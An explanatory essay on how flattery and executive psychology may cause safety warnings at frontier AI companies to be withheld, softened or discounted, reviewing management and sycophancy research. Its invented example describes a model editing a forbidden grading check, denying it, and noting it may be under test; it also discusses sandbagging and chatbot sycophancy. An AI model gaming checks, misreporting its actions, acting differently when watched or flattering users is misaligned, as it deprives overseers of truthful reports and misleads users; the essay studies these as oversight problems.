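# How executives' susceptibility to flattery distorts safety information inside AI companies

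## How a safety warning travels from a tester to the chief executive

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before such a company releases a model, its staff test it for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and the chief executive usually makes the final decision on whether to release it. Chief executives rarely run the tests themselves, so most of what they know about a model's dangers comes from their staff. Organisational researchers use the term "upward reporting" for this flow of information from staff to their superiors, up to the chief executive and the board.

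An old worry about upward reporting is that a leader who enjoys praise and dislikes bad news will, over the years, hear more praise and less bad news. At a frontier AI developer, the missing news may concern a dangerous model. People can win a leader's favour through flattery, which is praise that overstates what the speaker believes, or through opinion conformity, which is voicing more agreement than one has. Researchers use the term ingratiation for both. Nobody has published a measurement of flattery inside an AI company. The evidence comes from laboratory experiments, studies of other firms and accident inquiries, so applying it to AI developers is an inference.

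### Tests, red teams and safety frameworks

An evaluation is a test of a model whose result people can compare with a threshold they chose beforehand. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) distinguishes automated evaluations, which the company runs on every model the framework covers, from "deep dives", which are slower and can include laboratory studies and outside assessors. The biological weapons evaluations, for example, test how well a model helps at each of five stages, from the first idea to the release of an agent, including how well it troubleshoots laboratory work.

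A red team is a group assigned to find a system's dangerous behaviour or weaknesses before others do. Its members improvise and follow up whatever looks odd, while evaluators tend to put the same questions to every model.

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which test results require which safeguards, and who decides. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, which they think may be natural in such a young field. They scored documents and warn that a company's practice may differ from them. This caveat also applies to every formal chain of reporting described below. The rules also change quickly. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models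 Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework.

### An invented finding on its way up

The company, the people and the numbers in this example are invented; the comparisons with OpenAI and Anthropic are real.

Three weeks before a release, a tester on the red team gives the new model a software repair job and forbids it to edit the automatic check that grades the repair. She runs the job 500 times, and in 60 runs the model edits the check anyway. When she asks whether it changed the check, it answers no in 45 of those 60 runs. In 30 of those 45, the reasoning it writes before answering includes a remark that this may be a test. "Deceives its testers" here means only that the model's answer contradicts the log of what it did.

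The tester writes a full account, eleven pages with transcripts. It ends with a recommendation to hold the release until somebody knows whether the model does this in ordinary use.

Her team lead decides whether the finding is sound enough to send up. A badly worded instruction can produce strange results, so he asks a colleague to repeat the job with new wording. The colleague gets the same result. The team lead writes half a page about it and puts it alongside half-pages on the team's nine other tests.

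The head of safety gets a bundle like this from each of several leads and writes the report that the decision makers will use, in which the finding is now a paragraph. OpenAI describes a similar arrangement, although its recent history is in dispute. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and had divided its work by subject among senior staff elsewhere. Constantin concluded that no single team had the whole picture any longer. OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team and says that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to one head of safety, which would put one person over all three subjects.

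Next, an internal advisory group of senior staff reads the report and recommends what to do. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes OpenAI's version, the Safety Advisory Group, as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders. It can conclude that a model has or has not crossed a danger threshold, or ask for more research. In the invented company, the group recommends a two-week delay for further tests of deception. The finding takes up one sentence of its two-page memo: when the model has broken this rule, it denies it about three times in four, and nobody knows whether it does so outside tests.

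The chief executive reads the memo and decides. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the final decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive shares the decision with a Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy.

The board usually learns of a warning after the decision, from the people who made it. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, company leadership briefs the board's safety committee on the evaluations for major releases. The committee can require more information, but it has to know that there is something to ask about.

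### Why executives depend on summaries

If each of the tester's 500 transcripts is twenty pages long, her test alone has produced 10,000 pages. Her team ran nine other tests, and it is one of several teams. No chief executive could read all of this, and trying would be a poor use of time.

The volume of test results is also growing. In its 2025 announcement, OpenAI said that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that it had built up automated evaluations to keep pace. Its rules cover every frontier model it plans to release, agents that substantially advance the frontier even if only its own staff use them, and significant changes to how people can use an existing model. Each of these can bring new results. Expertise is another limit, because someone who can judge a virology test may not be able to judge a deception test.

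An executive can rely on summaries without being vain or negligent, but whoever writes them chooses which facts to include. Anthropic's procedure partly addresses this problem. Experts draft a risk report, colleagues comment on its gaps and weak methods, and the comments go with the report to the chief executive and later to the board. An executive who reads the comments can see what other staff thought the drafters had missed, but the tester's transcripts are still not passed on.

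Shortening a warning is harmless if readers would make the same decision from either version. The one-sentence version in the invented memo probably meets that standard, because it keeps both the rate at which the model lied when it had something to hide and the doubt about what happens outside tests.

### Why one result allows several readings

An inspector who finds a crack in an aircraft part can measure it and look up the permitted length. People who test AI models can seldom judge their results this way. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI treats the structured safety arguments of other industries as an ideal to build towards, but acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

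Part of the problem is deciding when a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI combines automated scores with what it calls "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. It treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to elicit its abilities. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, some evaluations can also help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score on them does not establish that the model has it. Test results can therefore understate or overstate the danger. Many companies' thresholds are vaguer. Stelling and colleagues found that they often rest on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached, and that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

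Deception is harder to assign to a risk tier than most dangers. OpenAI sorts the risk of losing control of a model into three tiers. A model in the lowest tier deceives only in "narrow, highly prompted scenarios". In the middle tier, it can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. The invented finding seems to fall between these two tiers. It is above the lowest because nobody prompted the model to lie, and below the middle because it comes from a single test and the tester could read the model's remarks about being tested. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement. Its Preparedness Framework lists sandbagging (underperforming on purpose) as a category for further research, not as one it formally tracks.

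In 30 runs, the model's reasoning mentioned a test. A relaxed reader will conclude that the model treated the job as a game, so the result is weak evidence about real use. A worried reader will answer that a model able to recognise tests may have behaved well in the other 440 runs because it recognised those as tests too. Both readings are honest, and the 500 transcripts don't contain enough evidence to decide between them. Anthropic cites this problem in declining to guarantee that it can always show its models will not commit serious sabotage, because the technology may become increasingly able to "detect and manipulate testing".

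Doubt of this kind does not always favour release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported in early August that OpenAI "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in its unreleased Astra model and was slowing the work down. By September 1, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model did have these abilities. OpenAI had acted on the possibility several weeks before confirming it, which counts against the suspicion that executives at these firms hear only what they want to hear.

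### How the warning gets lost

A warning can fail because staff withhold it, because they soften it as they pass it on, or because a leader gives it too little weight.

Suppose the tester's previous alarm turned out to be a bug in her own test, and her colleagues are all looking forward to the launch. She saves the transcripts in a folder and starts on the next job. If she knows that the finding might matter, this is employee silence, which means knowingly keeping back a concern or fact that might matter to the organisation. The team lead who waited for a colleague to repeat the test was not silent in this sense, because he meant to report the result, although the chief executive knew just as little in the meantime. Withholding is hard to study because it leaves very little evidence, and it is even harder for outsiders to study. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal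 Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) say that policymakers and the public cannot see enough of how developers govern the models they use internally. They want companies to disclose, among other things, what channels staff have for reporting incidents.

A warning can be softened using only true statements. Forty-five false answers are 75% of 60 runs but 9% of 500. The team lead correctly writes that the model gave a false answer "in 9% of runs". The head of safety turns this into "occasional inaccurate self-reports in an artificial coding task", which is defensible, and adds that the team is working on it. The advisory group sees no figure to question. The memo that reaches the chief executive mentions minor honesty issues, with monitoring in place. Nobody has lied, but the memo omits the tester's recommendation to hold the release and her point that nobody knows what the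 model does outside tests. An outsider would find it very hard to tell whether the lead chose the smaller percentage to please his boss or because he thought it fairer.

In the last version, the tester's sentence reaches the chief executive unchanged, but flattery affects how the chief executive reads it. Colleagues have spent the month praising the chief executive's instinct about the previous launch. The chief executive reads that the model denies its rule-breaking three times out of four, thinks that testers always find something, and releases on schedule. Discounting a warning like this is also the hardest of the three to establish, because a chief executive could weigh the same sentence properly and still go ahead, for example by giving the model to a few customers and logging everything it does. Saying that a chief executive gave the warning too little weight implies that there is a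 right amount, and specialists would disagree about the right amount for this invented finding.

A warning that was softened on its way to the chief executive needs a different fix from one the chief executive read in full and dismissed. Sending the tester's eleven pages directly to the chief executive would prevent the softening, but it would not help in the second case.

### The claim as five premises

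The claim that flattery distorts safety information inside AI companies packs several statements together:

1. Flattery changes how leaders judge.
2. Some leaders are more open to it than others, and their reactions to praise and to bad news teach staff what to say.
3. Staff then withhold warnings, soften them, or conform to the leader's opinion.
4. This has hidden hazards from decision makers in other organisations.
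5. It happens at AI developers.

Each premise needs a different kind of evidence. An experimenter can praise some people and not others, then compare their judgements. Researchers can use surveys and interviews to find out whether staff keep quiet, and accident investigators with access to the memos can find out whether silence has hidden a real hazard. For AI developers, there is a public record of documents, resignations and disputes, but nobody assembled it to study flattery.

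A later premise can also hold where an earlier one fails, because warnings can go missing for reasons other than flattery. A tester may keep quiet because she fears looking foolish in front of her own team, even if her chief executive is immune to praise. Investigators may find that managers never learned of a hazard and trace this to a tight schedule. An AI developer could also lose a warning because several people in turn each shortened a paragraph. For the whole claim to stand, praise or the wish to please has to be part of the reason warnings go missing.

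## What flattery does to a chief executive's judgement

The evidence that flattery changes leaders' judgement comes mainly from one 2011 survey of American chief executives. Laboratory experiments help explain why praise might have this effect, but a shopper judging a department store is in a different situation from an executive judging a dangerous AI model.

### What counts as flattery

In *Ingratiation*, an encyclopedia entry, the psychologist Roos Vonk defines ingratiation as things a person does in order to be liked. Edward Jones, whose 1964 book opened the modern study of the subject, noted that ingratiators usually want to be liked in order to get something else, such as a raise or a loan. Whether an act is ingratiation therefore depends on its motive. Helping a friend study for an exam, for example, is just kindness unless the helper does it because she wants to use the friend's car.

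In *Set up for a Fall*, the survey of chief executives, Park, Westphal and Stern (2011) studied only exaggerated flattery and exaggerated agreement with the executive's opinions. They treated feigned agreement as an indirect compliment, because endorsing an executive's opinion also endorses the judgement behind it.

The two definitions classify some ordinary cases differently. A manager who thinks the last launch was brilliant, and tells the chief executive so a week before pay reviews, is ingratiating in Vonk's sense. Park and colleagues' narrower definition would exclude this praise because it is not exaggerated. That definition is more useful for safety information, since accurate praise, whatever the motive, tells the executive what a colleague really thinks.

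Courtesy is a less clear case, but Vonk includes it, citing people who keep quiet about a colleague's terrible new hairdo because it makes life easier. The same habit does harm when people keep quiet about a flaw in the executive's plan.

Some flattery contains no false statements. One manager told Park and colleagues that they had congratulated a chief executive on leading a company through a rough patch. The industry was recovering, which could have been the main reason for the turnaround, "but I didn't mention that". Jones had described flatterers as conveying "the truth but not the whole truth", and Park and colleagues count such remarks as flattery. The invented team lead who chose the 9% figure did the same with a test result.

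Flatterers can also persuade themselves first. Fradera (2016) described a study of directors at large American companies who were about to meet another director they hoped to win over. Beforehand, they thought about that person in ways that made them like him or her more, which made their flattery more convincing. If this works completely, the praise is sincere by the time of the meeting, so it does not count as flattery under a definition that requires overstating one's beliefs.

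Ignorance seems a poor explanation for directors' agreement. Park and colleagues found that directors who feigned more agreement felt about as well prepared to discuss strategy as other directors did (the correlation was −0.03).

Only the speaker can know the motive behind a compliment, and Vonk thinks speakers often don't notice it themselves. Researchers therefore can't count flattery by listening in on meetings. They have to ask people who flatter, or produce flattery themselves in an experiment.

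### Why the target seldom notices

Onlookers spot flattery quickly, especially when a junior person who obviously needs something praises a senior one. The person being flattered is less suspicious. Vonk's explanation is that both sides get what they want, so neither has much reason to examine the exchange.

Park and colleagues use research on persuasion to explain how flattery distorts judgement. People check a message less carefully when it reflects well on them. They also search their memories for supporting evidence, such as an old success or a similar remark from someone else, so each compliment makes the next one easier to believe. A chief executive who has heard the same praise from several colleagues will tend to overestimate how many others share the view. Praise from fellow executives is especially persuasive because they seem qualified to judge. Skilled flatterers strengthen these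 effects. In earlier research by Stern and Westphal, managers often began by mentioning a political party or religious organisation they shared with the target, or phrased the compliment as a request for advice.

Recognising flattery only partly protects people against it. In experiments summarised by HKUST (2010), the university's researchers Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta showed people a department store leaflet that complimented their fashion sense. According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, participants overwhelmingly recognised the leaflet as flattery with a commercial motive. Even so, those who had five seconds to answer each question rated the store and its sincerity far more favourably than those who could take their time, apparently because their first reaction was still positive despite their scepticism.

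In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon from the flattering store and one from a store that had not flattered them. When they chose immediately, 54% took the flattering store's coupon. When they came back three days later, 80% did. Chan and Sengupta attribute the increase to the deliberate correction fading while the automatic liking remained. In a third experiment, bad news about the store, such as high prices, lowered people's considered opinion of it but did not change their automatic reaction. Participants who had first written about one of their own good qualities were less susceptible to flattery, and those who had written about something they wanted to change in themselves were more susceptible.

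People choosing a coupon have little at stake, and they may take more care in a boardroom. The experiments also measured people's opinions of the flatterer, not their opinions of themselves. *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996) has the same limitation. It combined 69 studies and found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on how people rated the flatterer's performance and a significantly stronger one on how much they liked the flatterer. The effects also depended on how transparent the attempt was, whether it was directed up, down or across the hierarchy, and whether the person judging was its target or an onlooker.

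Simply liking a flatterer could still affect a chief executive's safety decisions. Suppose a team lead flatters the chief executive and a tester does not. When the two disagree about a finding, the lead starts with an advantage unrelated to the test transcripts.

### A survey of 451 chief executives

Park and colleagues studied how ingratiation affects its target, a question few researchers had asked. In January 2001 they sent questionnaires to the chief executives of 1,350 randomly selected American public companies with sales above $100 million, excluding anyone with less than a year in the job. Of these, 572 answered. The researchers then dropped executives who left within three years and those for whom they had too few answers from directors about turnover, reducing the sample to 451.

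They also wrote to 7,683 people who were in a position to flatter these executives, and 3,135 replied. Some were outside directors (board members who are not employees) of companies where the chief executive also sat on the board. Others were top managers, at the executive's own company or elsewhere, who had been in touch with him or her during the past year.

One question asked how often in the past twelve months the respondent had complimented the chief executive "in a way that slightly exaggerates" his or her insight on a strategic issue. On average, respondents reported doing so 3.64 times and voicing agreement they didn't fully feel 3.31 times. A chief executive with twenty such contacts would therefore hear about 73 exaggerated compliments a year on strategic insight alone.

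The chief executives' counts of compliments closely matched what the flatterers reported, although the flatterers were asked about exaggerated compliments and the executives about compliments in general.

| What Park and colleagues measured | How they measured it |
|---|---|
| Flattery and opinion conformity | Six questions to potential flatterers about how often they had exaggerated their praise or agreement in the past year |
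| Overconfidence | The chief executive's rating of his or her own strategic judgement and leadership, minus the average rating that the potential flatterers gave |
| Company performance | Return on assets, share returns and market value relative to book value, compared with the industry |
| Change of strategy | Shifts over two years in spending on advertising, research, plant and overheads, in debt, and in the range of markets the company served |
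| Bad news | How many times colleagues gave the chief executive negative information of several kinds in the past year |

High-status executives, with prestigious board seats, elite degrees and club memberships, received more flattery, especially from people of lower status. Those who received more flattery were more overconfident. When their companies lagged behind competitors, the overconfident executives changed strategy less, and companies that changed less later performed worse. These associations are statistically solid but individually modest. The simple correlation between flattery and overconfidence was 0.24, so differences in flattery account for about 6% of the differences in overconfidence.

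In the paper, among companies performing at least one standard deviation below average, executives who received one standard deviation more flattery than average were eventually 64% more likely to lose their jobs. This is a relative increase, so a 10% risk would become about 16%. The estimate depends on every link in a chain from flattery to overconfidence, an unchanged strategy, continued poor results and finally the board's decision. The early links are statistically significant at the one-in-a-thousand level, but the full chain to dismissal is significant only at the conventional one-in-twenty level. The estimate does not cover flattered executives whose companies are doing well.

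### The bad news still arrived

Park and colleagues found no support for the common assumption that praise crowds out bad news. They asked both the executives and the potential flatterers how many times colleagues had passed on negative information about the company's performance, the execution of its strategy, competitive threats, industry conditions, and what outsiders such as investors thought of its leadership. None of these counts correlated significantly with flattery, and neither did the amount of positive or neutral information. Flattery's effect on strategy remained strong after the researchers controlled for all this information.

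The praise came mainly from directors and managers at other companies. For most of the executives, subordinates made up only a small part of the potential flatterers, and the results held when Park and colleagues left out the executives' own top managers. This also fits poorly with the usual story of subordinates flattering the boss to cover up bad news, since a director of another firm usually has no internal test result to hide.

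This evidence supports discounting over the other two ways a warning can be lost. The flattered executives heard roughly as much bad news as anyone else but did less about it. If flattery works this way at a frontier developer, better reporting from testers would not fix the problem. Nor would watching the staff for sycophants, since much of the praise might come from investors or the heads of other technology companies, though its source at these firms is conjecture.

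The result has two limits that matter for AI. Park and colleagues counted messages without grading them, so a memo about "minor honesty issues" would score the same as one about a model that lies three times in four, and the count would miss nearly all softening. The respondents were also chief executives and directors, who could not count a finding that a tester several levels down never sent.

Subordinates cannot hide falling profits or a falling share price from a chief executive, who can read about them in the accounts or the newspaper. The results of a deception test, however, reach the chief executive only if staff pass them on. Park and colleagues therefore leave open the possibility that staff at AI developers withhold more from flattered leaders than staff elsewhere do.

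Even "discounted" is partly an inference, because the researchers did not ask the executives why they kept their strategies. They argue that overconfident leaders blame poor results on the industry or on subordinates who carried out a good plan badly. This explanation is plausible and fits the figures, but they did not test it directly in the survey.

Favourable press coverage also seemed to make executives cling to their strategies, but this effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for flattery from colleagues. They suspect that executives respect the opinions of other executives more than those of journalists. Executives who more often sought strategic advice from people who were not their friends, or whose professional background differed from their own, changed strategy more, other factors being equal.

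### Whether the flattery caused the overconfidence

These executives weren't flattered at random, so something else might explain the pattern. The timing supports the later links, since the flattery took place in 2000 and the changes in strategy between 2001 and 2003. It gives weaker support to the first link, from flattery to overconfidence, because the ratings used to measure overconfidence came from the same survey as the reports of flattery, and overconfident people may invite compliments.

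Park and colleagues had ratings for 313 executives from two consecutive years, and their results hardly changed when they held earlier overconfidence constant. The same was true when they also held constant how much flattery each executive had received before, narcissism and the need for deference. High-status executives did not seek out lower-status company more than others did, which counts against the idea that they surround themselves with admirers.

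A more technical objection is that the paper measures overconfidence as the executive's self-rating minus the private rating from people who might be flattering him. A rater with a low opinion of the chief executive has more room to exaggerate and also lowers the average rating. Flattery and measured overconfidence could then rise together even if the executive's opinion of himself stayed the same. But the correlation between flattery and the private ratings was −0.03, so flattered executives did not have noticeably harsher critics, and most of the association must come from how they rated themselves.

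Park and colleagues' survey is good evidence that flattery, overconfidence and stubbornness go together among chief executives, and somewhat weaker evidence that flattery starts the process. A forceful, charming personality might explain why an executive draws compliments, thinks highly of his own judgement and sticks to his plans, and the controls would only partly account for this. Park and colleagues estimated the links together in a structural equation model, a set of connected regressions. The model fitted the data well, but other causal explanations could fit the same data.

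Applying these findings to AI developers adds more uncertainty because the companies studied were established American corporations of the early 2000s. The decisions also concerned budgets and markets, where an executive has years to change course, while a decision to release a model may take an afternoon.

### Flatterers, onlookers and boards

Keeves, Westphal and McDonald (2017), in *Those Closest Wield the Sharpest Knife*, surveyed executives and journalists and also found that managers who ingratiate themselves with their chief executive tend to come to resent him or her. The resentful managers were more likely to criticise the executive to journalists. Resentment was especially likely when the chief executive was a woman or from a racial minority. The Daily Herald's *Bosses, be warned* put the sample at more than 3,800 senior managers, along with their chief executives, over three years.

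In a post for the LSE's business blog, the three researchers explained why managers who flatter a boss might come to resent that boss. Managers who exaggerate their praise are being a little dishonest and acknowledging that they depend on the boss, and they find it harder to believe that they succeeded through talent. They then blame the boss for their own behaviour. This is survey evidence again, but it gives a chief executive reason to distrust agreement in a meeting, since the colleagues who agree most warmly may be the ones with private doubts. Outsiders also have reason to be careful with anonymous criticism of an executive, which may come partly from the critic's own resentment.

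Other employees watch how a leader responds to praise. In *Too Naïve to Lead*, Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2023) first surveyed 105 working professionals in Singapore, 69% of whom had seen a colleague flatter their leader. Of those who had, 39% had seen the leader grant the flatterer a favour, and 39% thought the leader did not realise what the compliments were for.

The researchers then ran experiments. In one, 181 academics read about a job applicant who flatters a senior professor and then asks for help. Some read that the professor agreed, and others that the professor refused. On a seven-point scale, those who read that the professor agreed rated the professor as more naive (2.44 against 1.91) and academia as less fair (3.17 against 3.89), though they also found the professor warmer.

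In another study, 164 people prepared a presentation for a $10 prize and saw messages in which a supposed competitor flattered the experimenter and asked for tips. Participants were less willing to take part in another study by the same experimenter if the experimenter gave the tips (4.98 against 5.83). They also thought the laboratory was less fair, but did not think the experimenter was less competent.

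Both groups in each experiment saw flattery, so the differences came from the favour, and some people would resent a favour to a rival even if flattery had nothing to do with it. The researchers addressed this in a later study that varied whether the favour was a response to flattery. For safety reporting, the important step is an employee's later decision whether to deliver bad news after seeing flattery rewarded, which these two experiments did not test.

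In the earlier research that Park and colleagues review, managers and directors who ingratiated themselves with a chief executive were much more likely to get the executive's recommendation for a board seat at another company. This puts skilled flatterers on the boards that are supposed to oversee other chief executives. Ithai Stern, one of the researchers, told the Kellogg School of Management (2012) that directors "do not really challenge the CEO", and that anecdotal signs suggested this norm had grown stronger even as boards became more diverse.

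### Agreement from a chatbot

Executives can now get agreement from software at any hour. AI researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with users when agreement isn't warranted. This fault led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Unlike colleagues, chatbots allow controlled experiments, because researchers can set how agreeable a model is and randomly assign people to different versions.

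*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models mathematically how sycophancy could mislead even a perfectly rational person. Suppose a user holds a hypothesis, h\*. Evidence from the world would follow the distribution p(d | true process), but a sycophantic model instead supplies examples drawn from p(d | h\*), the evidence the user would expect to see if the hypothesis were true. The user takes these examples for a fair sample and becomes more certain without having learned anything about the world.

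Suppose a chief executive thinks a new model is equally likely to be honest or dishonest. If it is honest, 95% of its test transcripts will look clean, and if it is dishonest, 75% will. Each clean transcript therefore multiplies the odds that the model is honest by 95/75, or about 1.27, so ten clean transcripts picked at random should raise the executive's confidence from 50% to about 91%. But if an assistant picks ten clean transcripts because the executive plainly hopes the model is honest, the executive will do the same calculation and still reach 91%. Those transcripts are worthless as evidence, because the assistant could have found ten clean ones whether or not the model was honest.

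A team lead who chose the same ten transcripts would mislead the executive just as much as the AI assistant. Opinion conformity can distort judgement this way without any compliment, so even an executive who is immune to praise would be misled.

In the accompanying experiment, people tried to work out the rule behind sequences of numbers. Among 105 participants who used OpenAI's GPT model with its default behaviour, confidence in their answers rose by 5.4 points over three rounds. This was a small effect, at 0.24 of a standard deviation (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.43). The rise is measured from these participants' own starting point, and some people may grow more confident simply by spending longer on a puzzle. For comparison, other participants saw random sequences that fitted the true rule, including ones that contradicted what they expected.

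*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes two larger, preregistered studies of how people judge their own behaviour, with 1,604 participants in total. In one, 804 people read about a dispute and saw an AI response that either endorsed their conduct or gave the answer most humans would give. In the other, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had set the agreeable version of the chatbot to endorse users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and it left people less inclined to make amends. A chief executive who asks a chatbot whether he handled an argument with his head of safety fairly is in much the same position as these participants, although he has more power to act on the answer.

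Results on confidence in general point the same way. A 2025 paper by Rathje, Ye and colleagues, cited in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), is titled *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, which is also its finding. The survey by Park and colleagues also links flattery to bad decisions through overconfidence. But none of these chatbot experiments set out to study executives, and a change in confidence after a few rounds of conversation may not last.

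Some effects may build up with use. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared a chatbot that affirmed people's views with a neutral one that presented several perspectives and, in two of its studies, with one that argued back. Comparing only the affirming and arguing chatbots couldn't have shown which of them changed people's minds. Over time, the affirming chatbot made interaction with other people feel more effortful and less satisfying. If this holds for executives, one who talks through decisions with an agreeable assistant every day may find the tester and her eleven pages more tiring than before.

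## Which leaders discount or punish bad news

Narcissism, overconfidence and power are common explanations for why a leader ignores a warning, and researchers treat them separately. Narcissism is a personality trait, overconfidence is an error of judgement, and power comes with a person's post, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Suppose a chief executive reads a tester's report that the new model denies its rule-breaking three times in four, and he releases the model on schedule. If he is narcissistic, he may take the finding as an attack and resent the tester. If he is merely overconfident, he won't resent her, and a list of his past forecasts that went wrong might change his mind. If power has made him stop listening, he would have listened ten years ago as a team lead, and his successor will probably stop listening too, so replacing him would achieve little.

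### Narcissism, measured from photographs and pay

Psychologists first used the word narcissism for a disorder, but personality researchers now treat it as a trait that everyone has to some degree. *Executive Personality, Capability Cues, and Risk Taking* (Chatterjee and Hambrick, 2011) defines it as the degree to which someone has an inflated sense of self and is preoccupied with having others reinforce it. The standard measure is a questionnaire, the Narcissistic Personality Inventory, but chief executives of public companies are rarely willing to take psychological tests.

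The two researchers had therefore built an index from public documents. For *It's all about me* (2007), they scored 111 chief executives of computer hardware and software companies on how prominently their photographs appeared in annual reports and their names in press releases, how often they said "I" or "me" in interviews, and how far their pay exceeded that of the company's second-highest-paid executive.

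A chief executive may have the biggest photograph because he runs the company, an objection Klein (2007) made in the title of his blog post on the study, *I'm Not Narcissistic, Just Really Important*. Chatterjee and Hambrick had two answers. Executives who moved between companies kept similar scores, while successive chief executives of the same company had quite different ones, so the index seems to reflect the person rather than the company. Experienced securities analysts also rated the narcissism of 40 of the executives, and their ratings correlated with the index at 0.82. This is high, but the analysts will have seen some of the same press releases, so part of the agreement may come from the executives' public image.

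In their 2011 paper, Chatterjee and Hambrick asked what makes chief executives bold. They followed 152 executives in the same industries from 1992 to 2006 and added up each company's yearly spending on research, plant and acquisitions. Less narcissistic executives spent more after a good year and less after a poor one. Highly narcissistic executives responded much less to the previous year's results and much more to favourable press coverage.

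They then looked at 131 large acquisitions across many industries between 2001 and 2008, and at the premium each buyer paid over the target's earlier share price.

| | No press praise in the past year | One highly favourable article |
|---|---|---|
| Less narcissistic chief executives | 28% premium | 35% premium |
| Highly narcissistic chief executives | 29% premium | 43% premium |

For a target worth $1 billion, one glowing article was associated with about $70 million of extra premium in the less narcissistic group and about $140 million in the highly narcissistic group. The other half of the pattern did not reappear, as narcissism made no significant difference to how strongly buyers responded to their own company's recent share returns. The evidence that narcissistic leaders respond more to praise is therefore better than the evidence that they ignore results.

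Neither study covers warnings from staff. Poor share returns are bad news, but they are public, so nobody needs courage to report them. Press criticism was so rare (fewer than 2% of the yearly scores were negative) that Chatterjee and Hambrick could not study reactions to it. They speculate that narcissistic executives might respond to critics by taking even bigger risks. They also cite laboratory research in which narcissists reacted to criticism with "extreme anger and repudiation", which is the closest the narcissism literature they review comes to describing punishment for bad news.

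### Why "overconfident" is hard to prove

Chatterjee and Hambrick avoid the word "overconfidence" because, they argue, nobody knows the odds of a particular acquisition. An observer can call a bet on a coin toss overconfident because its odds are known. But even if most acquisitions lose money for the buyer's shareholders, a particular one may still be a good idea. Judging by the result doesn't help either, since the same decision would be called bold if it worked and reckless if it failed.

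The objection is stronger for an AI release. Nobody knows whether the right probability that the hypothetical model deceives people in ordinary use is 2% or 20%, so nobody can show that a chief executive who estimates 5% is overconfident.

Park and colleagues got around the problem by comparing chief executives' self-ratings with their peers' ratings. Another way is to ask questions that have known answers and check whether confidence rises without accuracy, as Kelly See and three colleagues did in a set of studies on power.

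### What holding power does to listening

Power, in this research, means the capacity to influence others, partly through control of rewards and punishments. See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), in *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, measured how far people move towards someone else's estimate after making their own:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (adviser's estimate − first estimate)

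A person who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1. Averaging the two estimates scores 0.5 and is a good strategy when neither side is known to be better informed.

In their third study, See and colleagues had 254 adults estimate online how much money was in three jars of coins. They then randomly assigned participants to write about a time when they had power, a time when they lacked it, or their recent meals. Everyone then saw another person's estimates, which were actually the correct answers to the nearest dollar, and could revise their own. The average weight on advice was 0.19 for those who wrote about having power, 0.28 for those who wrote about lacking it, and 0.26 for those who wrote about meals.

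If a participant first guessed $20 and the adviser said $30, the participant would typically move to $21.90 after recalling being powerful and to $22.80 after recalling being powerless. The gap is real but small, with the assigned condition accounting for about 5% of the variation. Both groups gave the advice too little weight, and feeling powerful made this somewhat worse. Participants who felt powerful were also more confident in their first guesses (4.32 against 3.90 on a seven-point scale), although those guesses were no more accurate. This overconfidence explained part of the drop in listening.

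A fourth study asked 126 undergraduates to guess university tuition fees, using real advice of varying quality. The high-power group gave the advice a weight of 0.19, and the low-power group gave it 0.25. After revising, the high-power group was off by an average of $10,015 and the low-power group by $8,748. This difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.086), so the evidence that power makes final judgements worse is weaker than the evidence that it reduces listening. The low-power group came significantly closer to the accuracy it would have achieved by simply averaging its own estimates with the advice.

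The pattern is weaker in real workplaces. See and colleagues surveyed 208 people about to start a business degree, most of them still in full-time jobs, and asked an average of four of each person's co-workers how open that person was to advice. People who reported more power at work had slightly lower ratings. The simple correlation was −0.09, which is not statistically significant. The link became significant (−0.12, standardised) once the analysis controlled for sex, length of acquaintance and whether colleagues thought the person a good leader. Participants were on average 28 years old with seven direct reports, far more junior than the chief executive of a frontier developer. Co-workers also tended to rate people who took advice as good leaders, so ignoring advice in order to look strong may be a mistake.

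Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012) found much larger effects in *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking*. They used a similar writing task and, in one experiment with 132 students, coin jars as well. Students who had recalled having power gave advice an average weight of 0.14, against 0.63 for those who had recalled lacking it, a gap more than five times the one See and colleagues found. In another experiment, the researchers told some participants that their adviser had been among the top 5% of performers. Those who felt powerful ignored this expert completely in 56% of their judgements, against 6.7% for those who felt powerless. They also felt more competitive when facing an expert.

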